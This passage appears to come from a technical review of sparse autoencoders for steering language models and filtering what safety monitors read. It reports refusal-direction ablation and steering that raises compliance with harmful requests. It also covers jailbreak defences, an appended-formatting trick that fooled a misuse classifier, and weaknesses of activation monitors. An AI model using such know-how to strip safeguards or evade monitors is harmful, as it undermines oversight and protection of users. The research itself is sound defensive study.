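Some steering vectors still work after very aggressive filtering. In *Activation Steering with SAEs*, Conmy and Nanda found that a single anger latent steered GPT-2 XL better than the original anger vector, but the SAE's reconstruction of their wedding vector was slightly worse than the original.

Researchers have also rebuilt a refusal direction for Phi-3 Mini from two latents, using gradient pursuit instead of the encoder. Gradient pursuit, a relative of matching pursuit, searches the dictionary for a few directions that together fit the vector. Removing the rebuilt direction from the model's activations suppressed refusals more than removing the original did, with no loss of accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Encoding harmful and harmless prompts separately and subtracting the average codes identified the same two latents, which supports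 Mayne and colleagues' recommendation to encode before subtracting.

The refusal result may not be robust. It comes from 100 test prompts and got worse with more or fewer latents. The original direction may also have been easy to improve, because it was estimated indirectly from the weights of a modified model. The same approach produced a weaker sycophancy vector on Phi-3 Mini, and on two Gemma models no small set of latents reproduced the effect of sycophancy steering.

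A general-purpose dictionary may lack suitable directions for a behavior. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small SAE on activation differences, which they computed by matching each positive activation with the most similar negative one and subtracting the two. The SAE had 16 latents, of which 4 were active on average. Because it is trained on differences, it avoids the mismatch that Mayne and colleagues found, and a latent can represent "less of a concept". Its decoder has no constant term, so each reconstruction is just a sum of learned directions.

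To test the method, Hiramatsu and colleagues used a dataset of safe and unsafe answers. They expected the difference in means to make a model more willing to comply with harmful requests, but it usually did not. The small SAE suggested a reason, because some of its directions made the model describe requests as illegal or leave out the requested details. They removed one such direction r, scaled to length 1, from the steering vector v:

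v′ = v − (v · r)r

The results on StrongREJECT, a benchmark on which a higher score means more compliance with harmful requests, were:

| Model and layer | No steering | Plain vector | Rejection direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 13 | 0.018 | 0.057 | 0.352 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.046 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.084 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

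The effect was large in one of the four cases and absent in another. Where it occurred, the unwanted component was systematic. The training set had more than 6,000 answers of each kind, and its unsafe answers probably often included warnings, so a larger sample would have contained the same component. To remove it, someone had to recognize what the direction did.

In a separate test, the small SAE's directions usually changed the model's answers more consistently than the difference in means did. Part of this improvement came from a selection step in which language models chose the clearest directions. Hiramatsu and colleagues checked this by applying the same selection to randomly chosen activation differences, and in most settings the SAE's directions were still more consistent.

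### Comparison with simpler methods

*AxBench* compares steering methods on 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts come from the descriptions of SAE latents. Difference in means and the other supervised methods learn each concept from 144 synthetic examples, half positive and half negative. The SAE method steers with the latent whose description matches the concept.

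A language model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept, whether it follows the instruction and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0.

Prompting, or asking the model to include the concept, steered best, followed by fine-tuning. SAE latents steered worse than plain differences in means, even though the concepts came from descriptions of the SAE's latents. The benchmark tests single latents as steering vectors, but it does not test SAEs as filters for other vectors. Its results are a reason to distrust latent descriptions, which SAE-RSV relies on, but they do not show that filtering a difference in means makes it worse.

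Better descriptions help considerably. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labeled latents on Gemma 2 by checking which ones were active on Stack Exchange posts with a particular tag, such as "baseball." They dropped latents that scored poorly on an estimate of steering ability, kept the 50 best matches between latents and tags, and tuned the steering strength for each one. Steering with these latents came close to *AxBench*'s results for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, but did not fully match prompting. Keeping only the best matches also limits the test to concepts that the dictionary represents well. A developer usually starts with a behavior, and the dictionary may not have suitable latents for it.

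The evidence for SDCV and SAE-RSV doesn't include a comparison with a prompt that asks for the target behavior. The May 2025 SDCV tables include only filtered and unfiltered vectors, and the prompt baseline used by Wang and colleagues is "You are a helpful assistant." Wang and colleagues also tested LoRA fine-tuning on the same 50 pairs, which reached 10 percent on sycophancy, compared with 34 percent for SAE-RSV. A filtered vector is therefore a reasonable option when a developer has few examples and can't rely on a prompt, for instance because users may override it.

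## Running the model on filtered activations

Unlike filtering a steering vector, filtering the live activation removes part of the input to every later layer, so a developer has to run the model on the filtered activation and measure how much worse it performs.

### Writing the reconstruction back

To test full replacement, a developer runs the model on ordinary text up to a chosen layer, passes each token's activation through the SAE, and writes the reconstruction x̂ over the original x. The later layers then run on x̂. Three measurements are common:

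- The cross-entropy increase compares the average of −ln p with and without the replacement, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next.
- The KL divergence compares the two sets of next-token probabilities with each other and ignores which token actually comes next.
- Task scores compare the model's answers on a test, such as a set of math problems.

Filtering can lower a model's cross-entropy even when the KL divergence shows that its predictions have changed. Suppose the original model gives "cat" and "dog" 50 percent each as the next word, and the filtered model gives them 80 and 20 percent. The KL divergence is 0.22. The filtered model's cross-entropy is 0.22 higher than the original's if "cat" follows half the time, but 0.19 lower if "cat" follows 80 percent of the time. Whenever the original model's probabilities match the real frequencies, the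 increase in cross-entropy equals the KL divergence, which is never negative. A filter can therefore lower cross-entropy only by correcting probabilities that were wrong for the text.

Replacing a layer's activations with an ordinary SAE's output raises cross-entropy. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, trained a TopK SAE with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active, at each of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model. Filtering one layer at a time raised cross-entropy by 0.07 at layer 3, 0.11 at layer 11 and 0.39 at layer 15, the last. Perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy, rose by 7, 12 and 48 percent. At layer 11, the SAE recovered 98 percent of the prediction quality lost when the activation is deleted altogether. This percentage makes the damage look small because deletion raises cross-entropy by about 6, and 2 percent of 6 is still 0.12. These SAEs were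 trained on only 100 million tokens, so larger public ones may do less damage.

### Replacing several layers at once

When SAEs filter several layers in one pass, an error at one layer makes the next SAE's input differ from its training data. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) replaced the activations at four, five or seven layers of Gemma 2 9B in a single pass with reconstructions from ordinary SAEs with 160 active latents each. Cross-entropy rose by 1.59 to 2.37, which multiplies perplexity by 5 to 11.

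The total damage can still be less than the sum of the damage at each layer. Poduval and colleagues define overinteraction as the damage with all the layers replaced, minus the sum of the damage with each layer replaced alone. For ordinary SAEs on four layers of another model, Pythia-1.4B, overinteraction was strongly negative. One likely reason is that content lost at one layer can't be lost again at the next. A developer who tested the layers one at a time and added up the results would therefore have greatly overestimated the total damage.

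Much of a layer's activation carries over from earlier layers, and ordinary SAEs learn it again each time. ReSAE first fits a linear map that predicts one selected layer's activation from the previous one's:

x₂ ≈ Ax₁ + c

It then trains the later SAE only on the difference between x₂ and this prediction. No SAE has reconstructed this difference yet, so it is not the unexplained residual e. When the model runs, the filter predicts x₂ from the previous layer's reconstruction. If that reconstruction contains an error δ, both x₂ and its prediction shift by about Aδ, so the shift cancels before the SAE encodes the difference. The error remains in the output, but it affects the next encoder less.

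On Gemma, ReSAE roughly halved the damage, to between 0.74 and 1.09, which still multiplies perplexity by 2 to 3. On Pythia, it did better than ordinary SAEs only with 160 or more active latents per layer. Its reconstructions explained less of the variance than those of ordinary SAEs, which is further evidence that explained variance is a poor guide to how well a reconstruction preserves the model's performance.

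Part of the gain may come from using more latents. Each ReSAE reconstruction builds on the earlier ones, so the last of four layers can use four times as many active latents as an ordinary SAE at that layer. ReSAE was also usually worse on Pythia at removing an irrelevant cue without harming a classifier, which matters for dropping latents selectively.

Poduval and colleagues also gave each SAE the clean activation from an unmodified run, and ReSAE then raised cross-entropy on Gemma by only 0.03 to 0.06. But if the replacement covers every token, the last layer's reconstruction overwrites the effects of the earlier replacements, so errors can't accumulate. Only the single-pass figures apply to a deployed filter.

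### A replacement that lowered cross-entropy

Zeng and colleagues report an SAE whose reconstructions improved the model's predictions. ScopeSAE trains one SAE on activations from several layers and, for each token, filters only the layer that matters most to the next prediction. It scores each layer from 3 to 11 by

s = x · g

where g is the gradient of ln p with respect to the activation x, and p is again the probability of the next token. To a first approximation, s is how much ln p would fall if x were set to zero. The highest-scoring layer supplies that token's training example, and at run time the SAE replaces the activation at that layer only.

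With 64 active latents, replacing Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's activations with ScopeSAE's output lowered cross-entropy by 0.20, an 18 percent reduction in perplexity. A TopK SAE at layer 11 raised cross-entropy by 0.10 in the same comparison. ScopeSAE also lowered cross-entropy on three other models, by 0.12 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.29 on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.15 on Qwen2.5-0.5B.

The score depends on the token that comes next, so a choice among nine layers could reveal enough about that token to lower cross-entropy by up to ln 9, or about 2.2. To test whether this explained the effect, Zeng and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with the model's top prediction in place of the true next token, and retrained the SAE. Cross-entropy fell by 0.206, compared with 0.197 in the original version, with a standard deviation of about 0.01 across three training runs. Access to the true token therefore doesn't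 explain the effect. The version that uses the model's prediction is also the only one that could run in deployment, where the next token doesn't exist yet.

Choosing the layer does not lower cross-entropy by itself. When the same rule chose among ordinary SAEs trained separately at each layer, cross-entropy rose by 0.08. The way the layer is chosen also matters, since a variant that used running averages to stabilize the selection lowered cross-entropy by only 0.005.

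To find out which part of the discarded residual was responsible, Zeng and colleagues split e into a component along the gradient and a component perpendicular to it:

e∥ = ((e · g) / ‖g‖²) g

e⊥ = e − e∥

They then added each component back to the reconstruction. The last row of the table follows from the reported change of 0.197.

| Activation the model runs on | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| x̂ | 3.778 |
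| x̂ + e∥ | 3.667 |
| x̂ + e⊥ | 4.108 |
| x, the original | about 3.975 |

Restoring e∥ lowered cross-entropy by 0.11, so the SAE had lost something useful in that component. Restoring e⊥ raised cross-entropy by 0.33. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the SAE improves prediction by removing content perpendicular to the prediction gradient.

### Whether the improvement is denoising

The split adds less evidence than it seems to. Since x̂ + e⊥ equals x − e∥, the third row of the table uses the original activation with e∥ removed. The 0.33 is therefore the 0.20 that was already known plus 0.13 from removing e∥. And e⊥ covers 2,047 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions, so it is nearly all of e.

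The vector e⊥ also matters to the prediction. A gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and this SAE's error was about 24 percent of the normalized activation's squared length. At that size, a vector perpendicular to the gradient can still change the output a great deal, as the 0.33 shows.

Zeng and colleagues also found that e was less aligned with the gradient than a random vector would be, with an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.010 compared with 0.018 for random vectors. But their random vectors were equally likely to point in any direction, and that baseline proved misleading in the dispute over "pathological" errors.

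Replacement lowered cross-entropy by 0.44 on tokens where the model's top guess was right and raised it by 0.14 where the guess was wrong. The filter seems to make the model more confident in whatever it was already going to predict. Multiplying the model's final scores by a constant slightly above 1 can have a similar effect without removing anything from the activations. Zeng and colleagues don't report a comparison with this scaling, so some or all of the improvement may come from a change in confidence.

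The original models may also have been poorly matched to the test. A cross-entropy of 3.975 is a perplexity of about 53, which leaves much room for improvement, and filtering cut perplexity on Qwen2.5-0.5B by 68 percent. All four models were chat models, and the test text came from web pages. If chat training had distorted their predictions on such text, a filter could improve them by partly undoing that training. This can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary SAEs trained on the same pages made prediction worse. But if it is part of the explanation, filtering could also weaken a model's refusals, which come from chat training too. Running ScopeSAE on the base models would test whether the gain depends on chat training.

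The KL divergence also suggests that much of ScopeSAE's change to the model's predictions did not help. It was 495 for ScopeSAE and 109 for the TopK SAE. These figures are probably sums over a 512-token passage, which would make them about 0.97 and 0.21 per token. Zeng and colleagues attribute ScopeSAE's high value to better predictions, and any improvement does have to change the probabilities. But in the "cat" and "dog" example, a KL divergence of 0.22 came with a gain of 0.19, while ScopeSAE's 0.97 came with a gain of 0.20.

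Zeng and colleagues also froze the encoder and retrained the decoder with a penalty on KL divergence. The KL divergence fell from 495 to 98, but cross-entropy rose to 0.07 above the original model's, so the improvement disappeared. They take this as evidence that the decoder's directions produce the improvement. The decoder clearly matters, but the penalty pulls the output toward the original model's, so it would remove any difference between the two, whether that difference came from denoising, higher confidence or something else.

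Even a real improvement in next-token prediction would not show that the filter is safe. Suppose a system prompt tells a model never to reveal a customer's address. The activations may carry that rule for hundreds of tokens before it affects the output. Until then, the rule has little or no component along the next-token gradient, so a filter that keeps only what helps predict the next token may remove it. Average cross-entropy also includes predictions at later tokens, which depend on the filtered activations through attention, but losing a rule that rarely matters, like losing any rare content, may barely change the average.

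### Editing latents during generation

Developers who want to change a model's behavior usually edit a few latents and add e back, as O'Brien and colleagues did in their refusal experiment. To choose a latent to edit, they recorded which ones were active while Phi-3 Mini refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, then tested 52 candidates on 250 prompts. The table gives the results for the chosen latent, in percent.

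| Measure | No edit | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9 | 42.7 | 32.6 |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| Grade-school math | 82.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

The multi-turn attacks start with harmless questions and work toward a harmful request over as many as ten turns. Clamping made these attacks less successful overall. But at a clamp value of 12, the model also refused two-thirds of the safe prompts in one benchmark, and its MMLU score fell most of the way to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

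Clamping a latent for Western philosophy sometimes lowered scores even more than the refusal edit did, so the drop was not caused by refusal itself. O'Brien and colleagues also tried applying the refusal edit only when a separate classifier judged the prompt unsafe. This avoided most of the harm on safe prompts and benchmarks, but refusals of unsafe prompts rose by 28 points instead of 38 because the classifier missed some of them.

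Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, edit many latents by smaller amounts. Their method, Context-Conditioned Delta Steering (CC-Delta), pairs harmful requests with jailbreak prompts that contain them word for word. It encodes the request's tokens in both versions and averages the difference for each latent. After discarding latents that differ in nearly every pair, it uses a statistical test to find those that shift consistently. It then ranks these by the size of the shift relative to its variability and keeps the top n.

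During generation, CC-Delta adds α times the average difference to each selected latent, decodes, and adds the reconstruction error e back. Like any edit that keeps e, this only adds decoder directions to the activation x. The added vector is the same on every token, so a developer can compute it once and run the model without the SAE. Assogba and colleagues confirmed that the two forms give the same activations, and found that the editing step took 13 to 29 times as long with the SAE. Because CC-Delta filters the steering vector and leaves the live activation unfiltered, its success is no evidence that a model can run safely on reconstructions. Leaving the activation unfiltered also fits their finding that, across 13 Gemma Scope SAEs, reconstruction quality did not predict how well the steering worked.

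They compared CC-Delta with an ordinary difference in means at the same layer. The table gives safety scores out of 100, based on how harmful the answers were to 12 kinds of jailbreak. The scores for the two steering methods are from the safest setting that lowered general knowledge, instruction following and fluency by no more than 10 points each. The last column gives the scores with a reminder in the prompt to behave responsibly, which lowered none of the three by more than about 1 point.

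| Model | No defense | Difference in means | CC-Delta | Prompt reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 60.4 | 63.3 | 60.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 67.4 | 74.1 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.3 | 57.3 | 70.4 | 64.1 |

CC-Delta beat the difference in means on every model, though only barely on Gemma 2 9B. On Llama, the prompt reminder did better than both. CC-Delta's advantage over the difference in means was larger against PAIR, an attack that rewrites its prompt in response to the model's answers. With losses of up to 25 points allowed, CC-Delta raised Llama's safety score from 17 to 67, while the difference in means raised it only to 18.

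The difference in means averages over all the prompt's tokens, while CC-Delta uses only those of the harmful request. Restricting the difference in means to the same tokens made it ineffective, so the choice of tokens alone doesn't explain CC-Delta's advantage. CC-Delta also has two settings, n and α, while the difference in means has only α. On Llama, the difference in means tended to jump from no effect to severe damage, so some of CC-Delta's advantage may come from finer control over the size of the edit.

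### Checks before deployment

Any filter that discards e needs the unedited reconstruction as a control. A developer should run the same prompts through the original model, the model on x̂ with no latents changed, and the model on the edited reconstruction. Otherwise damage from the reconstruction can look like an effect of the edit. Zeng and colleagues ran steering tests that wrote edited reconstructions back without e, and used a language model to compare the steered answers with the original ones. With a TopK SAE, it rated the steered answer better in only 26 percent of cases when they amplified "helpful" latents, and in 34 percent when they suppressed them. Answers got worse under both edits, even though the edits were opposites, and a run on the unedited reconstruction would show how much of that came from losing e. If the filter adds e back, the unedited run matches the original model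 exactly, so a more useful control is an edit of the same size to an unrelated latent, such as the one for philosophy.

Benign tasks should include both tasks unrelated to the edit and safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. Most of the damage in the refusal experiment showed up in math and general knowledge. CC-Delta mainly hurt instruction following, where scores fell by 7 to 9 points at the settings in the table, even though general knowledge scores hardly changed on two of the four models.

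Long generations need a separate test because standard cross-entropy measurements feed the model real text at every step, so errors can't compound through the model's own output. If a filter had a 0.1 percent chance of derailing the text at each token, independently of the others, it would derail about 39 percent of 500-token answers and more than 99 percent of 5,000-token answers. A developer should have the original and filtered models write answers as long as those expected in deployment, and check whether the end of each answer still follows instructions given at the start of the conversation.

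## Filtering what a monitor reads

Filtering a monitor's input doesn't change the model's answers, so the main reason to do it is to make the monitor more accurate. Published comparisons give conflicting results on whether it does.

### Probes on latents and probes on reconstructions

One design trains the probe on the latents:

score = (the sum of uᵢzᵢ over the latents) + constant

The developer usually allows only a few nonzero weights uᵢ, either by selecting latents beforehand or by penalizing the weights. The other design trains an ordinary linear probe, with weights w, on the reconstruction. Since x̂ is b plus the sum of zᵢdᵢ, the score is

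w·x̂ + constant = (the sum of zᵢ(w·dᵢ) over the latents) + another constant

A linear probe on the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, like a probe on its latents, computes a weighted sum of latents. But each latent's weight depends on the probe's weight vector w, so the developer can't set the weights separately. The probe has as many inputs as one on the raw activation, and the filter removes only the reconstruction error e. Most experiments have used the latents as the probe's inputs instead.

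The argument for using latents is that a probe with fewer and cleaner inputs is less likely to learn accidental patterns. Activations in Gemma 2 9B have 3,584 dimensions, so a linear probe trained on 100 examples can almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. A probe on 16 latents could separate only about two in a trillion of the possible labelings, so a perfect score would be much stronger evidence of a real pattern. But this holds only if the developer chose the 16 latents without looking at the labels. There are more than 10⁶⁸ ways to choose 16 latents from 131,072, and a search through them can also find accidental patterns.

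The encoder computes the latents z from the activation x, so z can't contain any information that x lacks. Any probe on the latents is also a classifier on x that runs the encoder first. If filtering helps, it must be because it makes a good rule easier to learn.

SAE latents can still help a monitor, because a linear probe on them can express some rules that a linear probe on raw activations can't. Suppose a property is present whenever some coordinate is far from zero in either direction. A linear probe on the coordinate can't express this rule, but a linear probe on two latents with opposite directions can, by adding their strengths. A small neural network could learn the same rule from raw activations if it had enough examples. Penalizing large weights also reduces overfitting without an SAE, so a fair test has to compare probes on latents with well-tuned probes on raw activations.

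### A test on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on 113 binary classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence logically implies another. They used Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope SAEs and took the layer 20 activation at the last token of each prompt. For the SAE probes, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the classes, then fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. The baselines on raw activations were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbors, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

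They evaluated probes by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether adding SAE probes to a developer's toolkit of methods would raise the test score. They assumed the developer picks the method with the best validation score, since picking the best of many SAE probes by test score would have overstated how well SAEs perform. With plentiful, balanced data, the developer would pick an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score would fall slightly.

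They expected this, since the SAE loses information and a raw probe learns well from plentiful data. They therefore tried four harder conditions:

| Condition | What they varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 percent positive examples | No average gain |
| Label noise | 0 to 50 percent of training labels flipped | No average gain |
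| Covariate shift | Test prompts altered on eight tasks | Often worse than logistic regression |

The toolkit comparison may be slightly unfair to SAEs when data are very scarce, because several methods tie with perfect validation scores and the procedure breaks ties in favor of an SAE probe even if it is worse. But logistic regression also beat SAE probes on average in direct comparisons. The results for the first three conditions were similar on Llama-3.1-8B.

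### Why label noise is a hard case for the filter

Kantamneni and colleagues found that an SAE probe on 128 latents had no average advantage over logistic regression at any level of label noise, though it won on many individual datasets. Denoising might be expected to help most when labels are noisy, because a probe on a few meaningful latents is less able to memorize wrong labels than a more flexible probe. The validation labels were also wrong, so they compared the two probes directly instead of using the toolkit procedure.

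A likely reason is that the SAE filters the activations, but the errors are in the labels. Suppose a developer flips a fraction f of the labels in a balanced dataset. On average, the measured difference in each latent's strength between the two classes shrinks to 1 − 2f times its true size, but the sampling error stays about the same. With 1,024 examples and 40 percent of the labels flipped, a latent whose averages truly differ by one standard deviation will seem to differ by only 0.2 standard deviations, or about 3.2 standard errors. Among 16,384 latents, about 22 unrelated ones would reach that level by chance if all were equally variable. The top 128 would probably include the right latent but also many unrelated ones, and the probe would have to tell them apart using the same bad labels.

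### When a latent is narrower than the concept

The covariate-shift tests changed the prompts while keeping the question the same, for instance by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. In one task, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room." The best latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English prompts but only 0.64 on French ones. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent activated most on the English version and not at all on the French one.

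They also asked a language model to rank latents by relevance and dropped those that seemed accidental. This raised the AUC on altered prompts by 0.02 and 0.05 on two tasks, far less than the AUC lost when the prompts were changed, so the main problem was that even the relevant latents were too narrow.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied a more abstract property: whether a question can be answered from the information given. They used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, to choose single latents in Gemma 2. At layer 31, the best latents reached about 80 percent accuracy on SQuAD, compared with 90 percent for a linear probe on raw activations.

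Neither the linear probe nor the latents transferred reliably to new datasets. Both did well on equations with missing variables. On questions about celebrities' ages, a few latents did well but the linear probe did badly. The latents did badly on a set of yes/no questions. At layer 20, good latents existed for several of the new datasets, but training on SQuAD picked different ones. A developer without examples from the new setting can't know which latents to switch to. Combining several latents raised accuracy on SQuAD but didn't improve on the best single latent on the other datasets.

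### Anthropic's biology-misuse classifiers

An earlier experiment at Anthropic was more favorable to latents. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers on synthetic prompts to separate harmful bioweapons-related requests from harmless ones. They trained the SAEs on extra biology text and took each latent's highest strength in the prompt (max-pooling). They describe the work as preliminary.

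The clearest gain came on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in formats such as base64, where the classifier on latents had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the one on raw activations. On prompts written by people, the classifier on raw activations did slightly better. Max-pooling gave the latent classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt, which Bricken and colleagues suggest may have led it to overfit the synthetic data. Pooling therefore loses much of the advantage of having few inputs.

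A classifier trained only on the unexplained residual e, which a filter would discard, did about as well as one trained on latents or raw activations. Bricken and colleagues suggest that their L1 penalty made the latents too weak and left faint copies of the latents' directions in e, but they didn't test this.

Kantamneni and colleagues argue that part of the reported advantage came from a weak baseline. Bricken and colleagues had also max-pooled the raw activations, taking the highest value of each coordinate across tokens. That makes sense for latents, which are meant to have individual meanings, but not for coordinates, which mostly don't. A better baseline learns which tokens to attend to:

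score = the sum over tokens t of pₜ(xₜ · v)

where the weights pₜ come from a softmax of xₜ · q, so that they are positive and add up to 1, and the probe learns both q and v. On a random subset of the datasets, SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baseline 2.2 percent of the time. Max-pooling raised this to 19.6 percent, but when Kantamneni and colleagues allowed the baseline to pool in the better way, it fell to 8.7 percent.

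The same objection applies to *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), which found that latents beat baselines on safety-related datasets. Its SAE probes pooled over tokens, while the baselines used only one token. It also used a threshold to convert each latent's strength to 1 or 0, which made results worse when Kantamneni and colleagues tried it.

### The Rakuten deployment

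The best evidence for filtering a monitor's input comes from a commercial product. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector that finds personal information in messages users send to AI agents run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

The detector had to label each token in English and Japanese messages as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these. To protect users, Goodfire and Rakuten trained the detector only on synthetic messages, although it would have to work on real ones.

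The detector runs Llama-3.1-8B alongside the main model and reads Llama's activations at layer 12. Goodfire trained an SAE with 32,768 latents on English and Japanese text, then trained classifiers on either the latents or the raw activations. It picked the best type of classifier for each: a random forest for the latents and boosted decision trees for the raw activations.

The probe on SAE latents beat every other probe on recall, the share of actual personal information that a detector finds. It also lost much less accuracy than the other probes when moved from synthetic to real messages. A smaller language model that Goodfire had fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probe at finding the exact boundaries of each item, and beat it when finding half of an item's tokens counted as a success. Rakuten deployed the SAE probe.

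Two of the reported results are impressive, but they show the value of reading activations more than the value of filtering them. The SAE probe's F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, was 96 percent, compared with 51 percent when Goodfire simply prompted the same Llama model to find personal information. The probe also cost 10 to 500 times less than prompting larger models that performed about as well, but a probe on raw activations has the same cost advantage.

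Goodfire was surprised by the result, since earlier studies, including work on deception and harmful-intent probes, had found that SAE probes transferred worse. It offers four possible explanations:

- The shift from synthetic to real messages may be larger than the shifts in earlier tests.
- Its SAE had 8 times as many latents as the activation had dimensions, while most earlier SAEs had about 32 times as many. A smaller dictionary may split concepts less.
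- The detector labels individual tokens, while earlier studies classified whole prompts.
- Much of the data was in Japanese, which Llama-3.1-8B doesn't officially support. On the synthetic data, the SAE probe had no advantage in English alone.

The choice of classifier may also matter. A decision tree splits on one input at a time. If a property depends on whether x₁ + x₂ is positive, a tree needs many splits on x₁ and x₂ to approximate that boundary, but only one split on a latent that points along (1, 1). Trees therefore suit latents better than raw coordinates. Goodfire also tested attention probes, whose final step is linear. On raw activations, these transferred better than the trees but worse than the SAE probe, so the use of trees probably doesn't fully explain the SAE probe's advantage. An attention probe on latents also transferred worse than the SAE probe, so reading latents was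 not enough by itself to match it.

Goodfire's label-noise results also conflict with those of Kantamneni and colleagues. Goodfire corrupted between 1 and 50 percent of the training data, and SAE probes generally did better, including in English. But the corruption only swapped one kind of personal information for another, so a phone number might be labeled an address but never an ordinary word. Kantamneni and colleagues flipped positives to negatives, which directly trains a probe to miss what it should detect.

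The Rakuten result is a good reason to try latents when a monitor's training data are synthetic and the real data are multilingual. It doesn't overturn the average over 113 datasets, because it comes from one task and a developer can't tell in advance which result a new task will resemble.

### Finding flaws in the training data

Latents can be useful even if the final monitor doesn't read them. Bricken and colleagues looked at which latents their misuse classifier relied on and found one that counted strongly toward "harmless." It was active on academic formatting instructions, such as word counts and italics. In the synthetic data, most prompts with such instructions happened to be harmless.

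To test this, they wrote three endings, such as a request for an abstract and keywords, and added each one to the same 300 harmful prompts, for a total of 900. The probe that read latents now classified nearly all of them as harmless. The attack worked just as well on the classifier that read raw activations, so both had learned the same accidental pattern. Reading latents made the pattern visible but did not keep the probe from learning it.

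Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in public datasets. In one set of human and AI-written texts, a latent that responded mostly to punctuation separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.82. The AI texts tended to end with a period and the human texts with a space. In CoLA, a standard set of sentences labeled as grammatical or not, many labels conflicted with a latent for ungrammatical text, and often the label was wrong. One sentence labeled grammatical was "An example of these substances be tobacco." When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the vote differed from the label 25 percent of the time.

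CoLA is also a natural test of label noise because some of its sentences are mislabeled. On those sentences, the single latent did best, followed by a probe on 128 latents, then logistic regression on raw activations. But all three had about the same accuracy overall, so the single latent must have done worse than the other two on the correctly labeled sentences.

Simpler methods found the same flaws. Kantamneni and colleagues ran the raw probe for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, and its highest scores were on punctuation. Listing the CoLA sentences where logistic regression's most confident predictions differed from the labels also revealed many labeling errors. Tallying final characters, text lengths and common words in each class is even easier but won't reveal an abstract pattern such as academic style.

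Latents still have a practical advantage. A raw probe combines everything it has learned into one score, so its top examples may show only the strongest pattern, while a list of latents can show several. Public websites also provide descriptions and examples for many latents, but the descriptions alone aren't reliable. The punctuation latent was labeled as being about statistical data and measurements. Another latent, labeled as mathematical or programming notation, identified three news topics with an AUC of about 0.99, apparently by responding to the length of the text.

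Once developers find such a flaw, they can correct the data, for instance by adding harmful prompts with academic formatting, and then train a probe on raw activations. The latents help developers fix the training data, and the monitor doesn't have to run an SAE.

### What laboratories' monitors read now

Many monitors read text. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes the typical arrangement as one AI agent reviewing another's actions and written reasoning. Anthropic also has Claude review its own conversations for misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each response, to which the model replies with a brief safety assessment. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Claude Fable 5,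 the method caught 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1 percent of harmless conversations.

Even a 1 percent false-alarm rate produces 10,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations, so a practical monitor has to work at a low rate. AUC averages performance over all possible false-alarm rates, so a classifier with an AUC of 0.96 might catch fewer harmful prompts at a 1 percent rate than one with an AUC of 0.90. Developers should compare filtered and raw probes at the false-alarm rate they intend to use.

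Developers also have a growing reason to read activations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team is concerned about models doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The team has shifted from breaking models down into interpretable components to work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Some of Anthropic's production monitors are now based on tools that translate activations into text, though Lindsey considers these tools too unreliable to be the main defense.

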